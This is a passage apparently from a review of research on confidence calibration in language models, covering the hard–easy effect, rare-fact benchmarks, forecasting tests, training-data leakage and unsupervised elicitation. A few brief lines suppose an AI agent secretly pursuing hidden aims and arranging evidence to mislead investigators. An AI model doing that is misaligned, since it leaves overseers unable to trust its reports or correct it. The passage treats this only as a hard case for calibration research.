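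Someone who relies on a stated probability may not care whether psychological bias or noise made it wrong. The measurement flaw is different because it creates an apparent error that would disappear on a fresh set of questions.

### What happens when confidence moves too little

A simple formula shows how a weak response to difficulty produces the effect. Suppose that average confidence follows accuracy like this:

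confidence = 0.75 + 0.4 × (accuracy − 0.75)

Suppose a person's confidence equals 0.75 + 0.4 × (accuracy − 0.75). On questions with 95% accuracy, their confidence is 83%, which is 12 points too low. On questions with 45% accuracy, it is 63%, which is 18 points too high. Their overconfidence, meaning confidence minus accuracy, is therefore 0.6 × (0.75 − accuracy). The person would show no overall overconfidence on a test where their average accuracy was 75%, but would be overconfident on a harder test.

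It is tempting to conclude that this person's 63% really means 45%, but the formula doesn't imply that. Here is an imaginary model that answers 100 questions on each of four topics:

| Topic | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 85% | 97 | −12 points |
| Birds | 65% | 77 | −12 points |
| Chess | 85% | 73 | +12 points |
| Wine | 65% | 53 | +12 points |

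The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. Of the 200 answers it gave at 85% confidence, 170 were correct, and of the 200 at 65%, 130 were correct. The results look like a clear hard–easy effect only when someone sorts the topics by accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers. The best straight line for predicting confidence from accuracy then has a slope of about 0.4, as in the formula.

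People show something similar. When Juslin and colleagues sorted their 130 sets of results by average confidence instead of accuracy, overconfidence did not reliably rise or fall as confidence increased. With representative questions, it stayed near zero at every level of confidence.

A user who gets an uncheckable answer sees the model's confidence but not its accuracy, so the hard–easy effect is not necessarily a problem in itself. It becomes a problem if uncheckable questions come mostly from topics like chess and wine, where the model's confidence is 12 points too high.

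### Eleven language models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models using an analysis plan they had registered in advance. They classed five as reasoning models, including GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and six as chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The six question sets covered true-or-false trivia, school science, logic puzzles, reading comprehension, judging whether a supplied answer was correct, and predicting how long people live. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

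Results varied widely around the average. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o got 36% right with 86% confidence, while GPT-o3 got 97% right with 82% confidence. The puzzles were hard for GPT-4o, which was overconfident, and easy for GPT-o3, which was underconfident, as the hard–easy effect predicts. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science and reading, where they rarely made mistakes.

The trivia questions fit the pattern less well. Ten of the 11 models were overconfident on them, although most of the ten got more than 80% right. Language models evidently don't always shift from overconfidence to underconfidence at 75% accuracy.

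Question sets also differ in ways other than difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues built the life-expectancy set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty and very little else. A typical question describes an American man who has lived to at least 25, then asks at what age he will die and how likely that guess is to be within five years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the starting age or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The wider the margin, the easier the question.

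The correct probability comes from US Social Security life tables, which give the chance that a person who reaches a given age will die at that age. For each age within the margin, the researchers multiplied the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then added the results. Suppose a man has reached 80, the model guesses 81 with a margin of one year, and the death rates at 80, 81 and 82 are 6%, 7% and 8%. The chance that the guess is close enough is

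0.06 + 0.94 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08 ≈ 0.20

A calibrated model would state about 20%. The researchers measured a question's difficulty as one minus the chance that the best possible guess is right, so difficulty doesn't depend on how well any model did. This avoids using measured accuracy twice, which Juslin and colleagues criticised, and it rules out trick questions.

The effect was still there. With a one-year margin, the models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%.

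| LifeEval averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that the guess was close enough | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time, so both kinds of model guessed lifespans almost as well as anyone could. They differed in how well they judged their own guesses. A slope of 0.732 means that when the best achievable chance of success fell by 10 points, overconfidence rose by about 7, so confidence fell by only about 3. The reasoning models' confidence fell by about 8. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty.

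Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from having memorized the life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues had another model look for signs that a response used specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the two lowest slopes, and in none from Claude Haiku 3. Among responses with no such evidence, the average slopes were about the same as before, at 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for the others. But only 35 to 45 such responses remained for each of three reasoning models, so the evidence that reasoning models do better without using the tables comes mainly from two versions of Claude Sonnet, with slopes of 0.177 and 0.264.

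### Other ways of asking

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found the hard–easy pattern in three models from 2024, using science questions at high-school, college and expert level. As questions got harder, the models adjusted their confidence less than people did in an earlier study by Moore and Healy. GPT-4o got 95% of high-school biology questions right, with a calibration error of 3 points. It got 35% of expert chemistry questions right, with an error of 49 points.

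The researchers then asked for confidence separately. They showed a model ten questions and asked only how many it could answer, and collected its answers in another prompt. For Llama 3 70B, this cut the calibration error on expert chemistry from 51 points to 22. On college biology, where the model got 90% right either way, the error rose from 1 point to 17. The method mostly lowered confidence, so it reduced overconfidence on hard questions but made the model underconfident on easy ones.

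Confidence can also change while the difficulty stays the same. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models questions with answers already filled in, presented as either the model's own or the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in answers presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked about confidence. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also raised calibration error by about 13 points on average.

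The slope therefore depends partly on how developers train a model and how users question it. Michael and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their figures aren't estimates for current systems. The gap between chat and reasoning models suggests that the effect can shrink considerably.

### Are uncheckable questions harder?

Some uncheckable questions are clearly harder than checkable ones, such as the unsolved questions in the *UQ* study, where experts accepted few of the models' answers. Uncheckable questions may also be harder in general, because people are more likely to leave a question unchecked if settling it takes a lot of skill or money.

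But a question can be uncheckable without being hard. We can't check whether a particular patient would have recovered without a drug, but if 90% of similar untreated patients recover, 90% is a good estimate. Rain on a distant date is unpredictable, but forecasting its usual frequency on that date is an easy way to be calibrated. Calibration is also easy on the hardest LifeEval questions. Nobody can guess a young man's age at death to within a year, so a model only has to give a low probability. The chat models' large errors on these questions are worrying because many uncheckable questions also need an answer close to the base rate.

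Representative sampling is a partial remedy. A developer could collect the questions that users actually ask, draw some at random, and pay to settle as many of those as possible. This would be better than a benchmark of questions that earlier models got wrong, which would repeat the quiz writer's mistake of selecting for difficulty. The sample could then test calibration on questions that are expensive to check, but not on counterfactual ones, which can't be settled.

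### Judging difficulty without the answers

In LifeEval the difficulty is visible in the question, since a one-year margin is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year one. Few questions show their difficulty this clearly, and human ideas of difficulty are an unreliable guide to how well a model will do. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet got 52% of college physics questions right but only 49% of high-school ones.

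Models' own ratings of difficulty are not reliable either. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each in two versions. One version included an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, that left the correct answer unchanged. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 points, yet on average the models rated the problems with it as easier. Accuracy fell most on problems the models rated as easy. Anyone who used these ratings to decide which answers to distrust would have trusted the answers to the altered problems more.

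A model's stated confidence is already its estimate of how hard a question is for it. If that estimate were fully accurate, there would be no hard–easy effect to correct. A measure of difficulty can help correct this effect only if it contains information that the stated confidence leaves out.

### Using the slope as a correction

Suppose a developer measures the slope on checked questions and tries to undo it on the others. With the formula above, the developer would solve for accuracy:

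accuracy = 0.75 + (confidence − 0.75) / 0.4

For the model that answered questions on rivers, birds, chess and wine, this correction turns a stated confidence of 85% into 100% and 65% into 50%, although both original numbers matched the model's accuracy over the whole set. It therefore makes a calibrated model badly overconfident at the top, and it even turns a stated confidence of 97% into an accuracy of 130%. The mistake is to use a line that predicts confidence from accuracy to predict accuracy from confidence. When the relationship is noisy, these are different lines.

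A developer could instead predict accuracy directly from confidence or, better, from confidence and some visible sign of difficulty. This would probably work on LifeEval, where the developer could, for example, subtract about 25 points from a typical model's confidence whenever the margin is one year. But the correction may not carry over to other questions. Slopes on LifeEval ran from 0.053 to 0.996 depending on the model, and Michael and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise because the question set is unusual. The correction would also go out of date if further training made the model more accurate on hard questions.

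Evidence on whether calibration training carries over to other tasks in people is mixed. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had volunteers make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback. Calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

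The power grid guardrail rated a blocked change at a 3% chance of causing an outage, and it is unclear even whether that estimate should be raised or lowered. A 3% risk amounts to 97% confidence that the change won't cause an outage. If the change is unusual and hard to assess, that confidence may be too high, and the true risk could be 10%.

But noise could make the true risk lower than 3%. Suppose operators propose 1,000 routine changes with a true risk of 0.4% and ten dangerous ones with a true risk of 3%. The guardrail correctly rates all ten dangerous changes at 3%, but it also gives that rating to ten routine ones. The average risk among the 20 changes rated at 3% is 1.7%. To know which way to adjust the estimate, the operators would need to know how common dangerous changes are and how often the guardrail misjudges routine ones. They can't learn either from a record that contains only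 permitted changes.

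## Calibration on rare facts, new research and events after training

Researchers can get closer to uncheckable questions by picking checkable ones whose answers a model is unlikely to have learned. They usually choose obscure facts, unpublished research and events after the training cutoff (the date at which a model's training text ends).

### Rare facts

A model can estimate a compound's boiling point from what it knows about similar compounds, but it can't infer an obscure chemist's birthday, so its confidence in a date has to come from how strongly it remembers that date. If the birthday appeared a hundred times in the training text, the right date should stand out clearly from all the others. If it appeared once, the model may remember it no more strongly than dates that appeared near similar names. If it never appeared, the model can still produce a plausible date, and nothing else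 it knows will contradict it.

A model can still be calibrated on a birthday it has never seen, since it could give each day of the year about 0.3%. But first it has to recognise that it doesn't remember the fact, and models differ a lot in how well they do this. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 100 events from before their training cutoffs. The events came from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recall events in every category, but almost all their supposed memories of weather and politics were false. Many of these questions concerned a single day's figure, such as the highest temperature in Miami on 29 August 2023.

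The largest regular test of this ability is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, each with a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models can't search the web, and they are told that not answering is better than answering wrongly.

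The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions the model got right. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five has a hallucination rate of 100%.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, on the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

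The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining it with the other published figures gives a fuller picture of two models:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | about 7% | about 24% |

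Fable 5.1 recalled more of the facts, but Carbon was much better at declining to answer questions about facts it hadn't learned. Carbon's result is good evidence that a model can often distinguish the rare facts it has learned from those it hasn't.

The test doesn't ask for probabilities, so none of these figures measures calibration error. It subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model that maximized its expected score would answer questions on which it was 70% confident, and would get 30% of those wrong. A low hallucination rate can therefore come from caution or from self-knowledge, and so can the drop from 92% to 51%.

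The choice of questions also affects how well calibrated a model looks. Artificial Analysis tested its questions on leading models to make sure they were hard enough, and in October it removed those that had become too easy. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. If the testers drop 60 questions that every model answered correctly, the model gets 20 of the remaining 40 right and looks overconfident by 30 percentage points. Its hallucination rate would stay the same, because that rate excludes right answers, but the last row of the table would get worse.

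### New research

A hypothesis that will never be tested can only be judged by evidence from related work. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this by hiding the result of one experiment and showing them the results of others. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results, some from similar drugs or cells and some barely relevant, and estimates the probability that the hidden experiment supports the hypothesis. The study used 2,000 test cases in each of three areas of biology. Half the hypotheses were supported, and a forecaster who always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25.

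Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than that. When given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they rated the supported one higher about three times in four, so they did have useful knowledge. But the probabilities they gave the hypotheses were generally too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, though the word here doesn't refer to a model's confidence in its own answers.

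The even split may explain some of this. The researchers imposed it because their source databases were unbalanced. If most drugs don't affect most genes, a low probability is sensible for a hypothesis picked at random and looks wrong only in a test where half the hypotheses are true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

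The models also overreacted to new results, changing their probabilities more than the outcomes justified, and the order of the results affected the final answer. In the drug experiments, the two leading models gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect across the whole genome, which are weak evidence about any single gene. A smaller model that the researchers trained with a proper scoring rule was better calibrated and overreacted less.

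This is probably the closest of these tests to an uncheckable scientific question, but its experiments come from published databases, so a model may have read some of the hidden results. It also counts a hypothesis as supported if one measurement passes a fixed threshold. A model could be calibrated about which measurements will pass and still be wrong about how often the hypotheses are true.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided published answers by collecting 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. Unlike AA-Omniscience, it kept problems that AI could solve, to make the set representative. GPT-6 Astra, with tools and web access, got 49 of the 50 right.

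The experts had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but on review they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. The study shows how a faulty answer key could distort a measurement of calibration, though it didn't measure calibration itself because it didn't record how confident the models were. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and assigns its answers 98% confidence, but the key is wrong on 6% of problems. The model will match the key only about 92% of the time and will look overconfident by 6 points. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, only the key will be wrong.

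Chandra and colleagues found the mistakes because Astra's answers differed from the key. If a model and an expert had both copied an error from the same paper, the test would have counted the answer as right. How well a question can be checked depends on how reliable the best available answer is, so some questions that look checkable will become less so as models surpass the people who write the keys.

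### Events after the cutoff

Future events are the cleanest test, since nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast. Researchers often save time with a backtest, which uses events that have already happened but that the model should not have read about.

Nel (2025) built a backtest called KalshiBench for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* and gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The models predicted 64% to 69% of the outcomes correctly. Calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and only Opus 4.5 did better than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of events that happened.

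The figure for GPT-5.2 is probably wrong. The models were told to give the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Its other scores imply that it answered "yes" to only about 70 of the 300 questions, yet it gave a probability above 50% on all but one. If so, it was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, so it was overconfident by 15 points. The other models except Opus 4.5 show the same mismatch to a lesser degree, which also casts doubt on Nel's finding that they did worse than the base rate.

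Opus 4.5 was overconfident at both ends of the scale, even though it seems to have understood the prompt. Of the 20 events it put above 90%, 14 happened, as did 7 of the 36 it put below 10%. Some of its measured error is noise, though, because with this few questions even a perfectly calibrated forecaster that gave the same probabilities would have a measured error of about 0.06.

Yang and colleagues got much lower errors from a live test, Prophet Arena. They collected forecasts from 23 models before the outcomes were known, and by October 2025 they had results for 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.042 and a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.069 and 0.187 for Kalshi's prices read as probabilities.

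The models in Prophet Arena also had much more information, because each saw recent news and the current market price. A model could therefore do about as well as the market by copying the price. Forecasts got worse when the researchers took this information away. The result shows that models can turn good evidence into good probabilities, but an uncheckable question will have no market price, because traders can't settle a contract on an outcome nobody will learn.

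Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models without such help, showing them only the question. The 3,000 questions came from another prediction market, Polymarket. Half had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved from mid-2025 onwards. On the later half, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the 0.216 they would have scored by giving every event the overall frequency. The larger of the two Qwen models did about as well as that baseline, and the smaller one did worse.

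Scores varied more by type of question than by Claude model. Opus 4.1 scored 0.205 on sports and 0.102 on 34 questions about geopolitics, while the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same 34. The question sets are small, but these results are a reason not to assume that an overall score will hold in a new subject.

### The same model before and after its cutoff

Li and colleagues also split the Brier score into three parts for Opus:

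Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is greatest when half of the events happen.

| Opus on Polymarket questions | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from mid-2025 |
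|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

On the newer events, Opus was worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The typical gap fell from about 15 points to 11, although the margins of error overlap. Li and colleagues think the models hedged by staying near the base rate when they knew little. If so, a model can stay calibrated on unfamiliar questions by giving less informative answers.

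The researchers list training cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four Claude models, so those models' training data could include the outcomes of some of the later questions. Opus 4.1 gives a cleaner comparison because its estimated cutoff is March 2025. Its Brier score was better on events after its cutoff (0.183) than on events before it (0.211). More than half of that difference arose because the later events were somewhat easier to score well on, but there is no sign that the model did worse on events after its cutoff.

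Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found a much larger effect of the cutoff. He used 208 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money. All 11 models that had questions on both sides of their cutoffs were more accurate on the earlier events, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of 156 earlier questions right but 44% of 52 later ones. GPT-5.2 got 78% of 27 earlier questions right and 51% of 181 later ones.

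Douven also measured how far the models' probabilities were from 50%. They were significantly further away on the earlier events for only two of the 11 models. The other nine were less accurate on the later events but showed no clear drop in confidence, as one would expect of a model that can't distinguish recalled facts from guesses. He also tested 15 models on 94 events that resolved after all of their training cutoffs. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50% on every event.

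The two studies may disagree because they used different questions. Douven required at least 75 traders per question, while Li and colleagues sampled from more than 600,000 markets, many of which would have barely appeared in any training text. In Li and colleagues' data, the Claude models did slightly better on heavily traded markets than on lightly traded ones before 2025, and slightly worse afterwards. This suggests that memory helps mainly with prominent events, and that a model's confidence is most likely to be misplaced on new prominent events.

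Neither study compares one model's performance on the same questions with and without knowledge of the outcome. The closest comparison is between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. About 480 of Li and colleagues' questions resolved after Sonnet 4.5's estimated cutoff but before Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet 4.6's training data could have included those answers, but the model was not significantly better than Sonnet 4.5 on the set of 1,152 later questions that includes nearly all of those 480.

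### Leakage and the choice of questions

Leakage occurs when a model has already read the answer to a question meant to test its foresight. Using only events from after the training cutoff can help prevent this, but cutoff dates are uncertain. For GPT-5.2, Nel gives October 2025 and Douven gives September 2024. A model with web search can also find articles written after the event. Li and colleagues note that asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, citing an experiment in which such instructions failed to reproduce real ignorance.

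Leakage can make an overconfident model look calibrated. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of its answers to 100 questions. It remembers the outcomes of 60 and gets all of them right, and it gets 30 of the other 40 right. Its overall accuracy of 90% matches its confidence, but it will be right only 75% of the time on events that are new to it. Leakage also distorts comparisons between models. On Douven's original questions, the average forecast of the small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the large commercial models, most of which had later training cutoffs. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9%.

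A live test prevents leakage, but the questions that resolve early can still be a biased sample. For example, 100 questions might each ask whether a different event will happen by the end of 2030. If 30 of the events will happen, and ten of those happen by the end of 2026, then ten questions will have resolved as "yes" by that point. Most of the others can't resolve as "no" until the end of 2030. The questions resolved by the end of 2026 will therefore have mostly "yes" answers, and a forecast of 30% for each event will look much too low, even though it was correct. Nel's questions all resolved within 46 days, which limits this problem but leaves out slow developments.

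A large sample can also contain less independent evidence than its size suggests. The 1,367 events in Prophet Arena covered 72,136 contracts, but a single surprise can decide many contracts at once. Different models tend to miss the same events, too. In Li and colleagues' study, the average correlation between two models' errors rose from 0.42 on the earlier questions to 0.62 on the later ones, so agreement among five models is weaker evidence about a new event than about an old one.

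### How closely these questions resemble uncheckable ones

All three kinds of question limit how much a model can rely on having seen the answer. Live forecasts and unpublished calculations limit this most, since an obscure fact may be in the training text. They also resemble different kinds of uncheckable question. A forecast for next month is a good stand-in for one about 2030, and an unpublished physics problem is similar to an unsolved one that an expert could settle with enough work.

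But these tests include only questions that somebody expected to be able to settle. Prediction markets need precise rules for paying out, so they leave out vague questions. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a calculation with a checkable answer only late in their work, after they have built a theory and decided which questions to apply it to. A model excellent at the calculations may be much worse at those earlier judgements, and none of these tests would detect it.

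Uncheckable questions may also lack a base rate. A model with no information about this year's candidates has still been trained on accounts of thousands of past elections, so it can hedge by keeping its forecasts close to how often similar candidates won. Its training data contains far fewer cases in which investigators established what an AI system was secretly trying to do, or engineers learned what a blocked change to a power grid would have done. If Opus stayed calibrated on new Polymarket questions by hedging this way, the same method may not work on questions without a known base rate.

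The biology experiments come closest to questions about hidden causes and counterfactuals, because a drug's effect depends on what the cells would have done without it. But experimenters can compare treated cells with untreated ones, while a single past decision by a person or an AI agent has no control group. An agent with something to hide may also arrange the evidence to mislead even a careful reader, which cells don't do.

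## What training on checkable answers teaches about harder questions

Developers who want good answers to questions that nobody can check have to train their models mostly on questions that can be checked, which are usually easier. That training could make a model more accurate on the harder questions, and it could also bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. It can do the first without the second. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy on hard questions from 50% to 60% and its average confidence from 55% to 85%. The model's overconfidence has then grown from 5 percentage points to 25, even though more of its answers are right.

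### Accuracy on harder questions

Easy-to-hard generalization is improvement on hard questions that comes from training only on easy ones. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that training on easy problems did not always improve language models' performance on harder ones, but could do so for reward models, which score other models' answers. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues had explored a related idea called weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, in the hope that it will do better than the supervisor.

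Both 2024 studies relied at least partly on human standards of difficulty, such as school grade. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead measured how hard questions are for models. They collected published results for thousands of models on six sets of test questions, and analysed them with item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare exam questions. In the version they chose, each model has an ability and each question has a difficulty on the same scale:

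chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. The researchers looked for the abilities and difficulties that best explained which models had answered which questions correctly.

The resulting difficulties were largely unrelated to human ones. In a set of competition-style maths problems, questions with longer answers tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.56), but on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, they tended to be slightly easier (−0.28).

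Kordi and colleagues then sorted each set of questions into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned a model (trained it a little further) on one bin and tested it on the other nine, then repeated this for every bin, using seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test bins grew. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the largest model improved on nearby bins after training on the easiest one, but its results worsened quickly on the harder half. When the gap was large, models sometimes did worse than they had before fine-tuning.

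The researchers think earlier studies overestimated transfer because their "hard" sets included many questions that models find easy. This is plausible, but weak transfer can have other causes. Training made almost no difference on ARC, a set of 1,170 school science questions, but each model trained on only 117 of them. The study also has no results for training and testing on different questions from the same bin, so it doesn't show how much improvement was possible. The finding that transfer fades with distance is more convincing, because it held across two model families and several sets of questions.

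This finding is hard to apply to uncheckable questions. Item response theory places questions in the ten bins based on which models answered them correctly, so it can't place a question whose answers can't be checked. A developer therefore wouldn't know how far the question's difficulty is from that of the questions used in training.

Questions can also differ in form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested models on planning problems, such as finding the shortest time needed to prepare a dish when some steps can happen at once. Each problem was presented in ordinary language, as a graph of steps and as computer code, with the same underlying calculation. None of four common training methods reliably improved performance on the ordinary-language versions when models were trained on graphs or code alone.

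A small Qwen model that trained on graphs first and ordinary language afterwards got 78% of the ordinary-language problems right, compared with 70% after the same amount of training on ordinary language alone. But the second stage still required correct answers to ordinary-language problems. A developer who can score only the formal version of a problem, such as a program or a theorem, shouldn't assume that training on it will improve answers to the informal version.

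### Training without an answer key

Unsupervised elicitation is an attempt to draw out a model's existing knowledge without using anyone else's answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a model labels a set of claims as true or false and then trains on its own labels. The method searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other.

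Suppose the claims are 100 proposed solutions to maths problems. The procedure hides one label, shows the model the other 99, and records how much probability the model gives to the hidden one. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. If the labels match which solutions are correct, and the model can recognise correct solutions, it should predict each hidden label well. The model would also predict well if every label were "true", so the method adds a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. The search begins with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the total score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a poor start.

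Training on the model's own labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones. On school maths solutions, a Llama 3 model reached 77.0% accuracy with its own labels and 78.1% with the correct ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The method also worked on a task that people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80% with either set of labels. A model can therefore learn to do a task better than the people who would otherwise label its examples.

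Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which the method should fail. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, without giving the model this rule. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favours mentioning the sun. The researchers conclude that their method can elicit only concepts that are already "salient" to the model. This leaves open what happens when something else is more salient than truth.

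### Three stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test this problem and two others. They compared unsupervised methods, easy-to-hard training and combinations of the two, using Llama 3.1 models. They replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a procedure that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. In this procedure, the model labels the examples several times, each time using its previous labels as a guide. Most of the other methods were probes, which look for a pattern in a model's internal states that separates true claims from false ones.

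To make something more salient than truth, the researchers gave the models maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a remark that a professor favoured one solution, which they picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation or a change of tense had much less effect.

The methods did worse on political statements that had separate labels for factual accuracy and for political leaning. With a prompt about the statements' accuracy, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes of one type. A developer without the correct labels might have mistaken these labels for judgements of fact.

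A second problem is that real datasets are often unbalanced. For example, most of the computer commands that a security team sees are harmless, and the team may not know which ones aren't. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets of command sequences in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then tested whether the methods gave safe sequences higher scores than malicious ones. A method's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen safe sequence higher than a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

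Only one method, a probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. The higher score is a striking example of easy-to-hard generalization, since comparing numbers seems to have almost nothing to do with spotting malicious commands. Unbalanced maths data caused less trouble. Two types of probe did as well as usual, or better, when all the training solutions were wrong, but did worse when they were all correct.

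The remaining test mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. A good method would give very high or low scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the value judgements. The researchers measured this with equal weight on the two kinds of claim:

relative confidence = ½ × (variance of maths scores) / (variance of all scores)

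If correct solutions score 1 and incorrect ones −1, relative confidence is 1 when every value judgement scores 0, and 0.5 when half of the value judgements score 1 and the other half −1. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6, including some that distinguished correct from incorrect maths solutions well.

A low score here can mean overconfidence, but the measure also falls if a method gives the value judgements a different average score. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some methods separated the two kinds of claim only because they looked so different. The relabelling procedure, though, was overconfident. It judged the maths well but gave similarly extreme scores to many of the value judgements.

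Combining several methods sometimes helped, but no combination worked reliably. The study didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, so we don't know from it whether Wen and colleagues' full method would fail in the same ways. Its results still show that success on standard test questions is weak evidence of success elsewhere, because those questions usually have none of the three problems. Canavan and colleagues warn that if people use such a method where nobody knows the answers, it could fail unnoticed until it does serious damage.

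### A reward for calibrated confidence

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had language models label a proposed answer true or false, and used the probability of "true" as a measure of confidence. More recently, researchers have trained models to state their confidence as a calibrated number. Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence.

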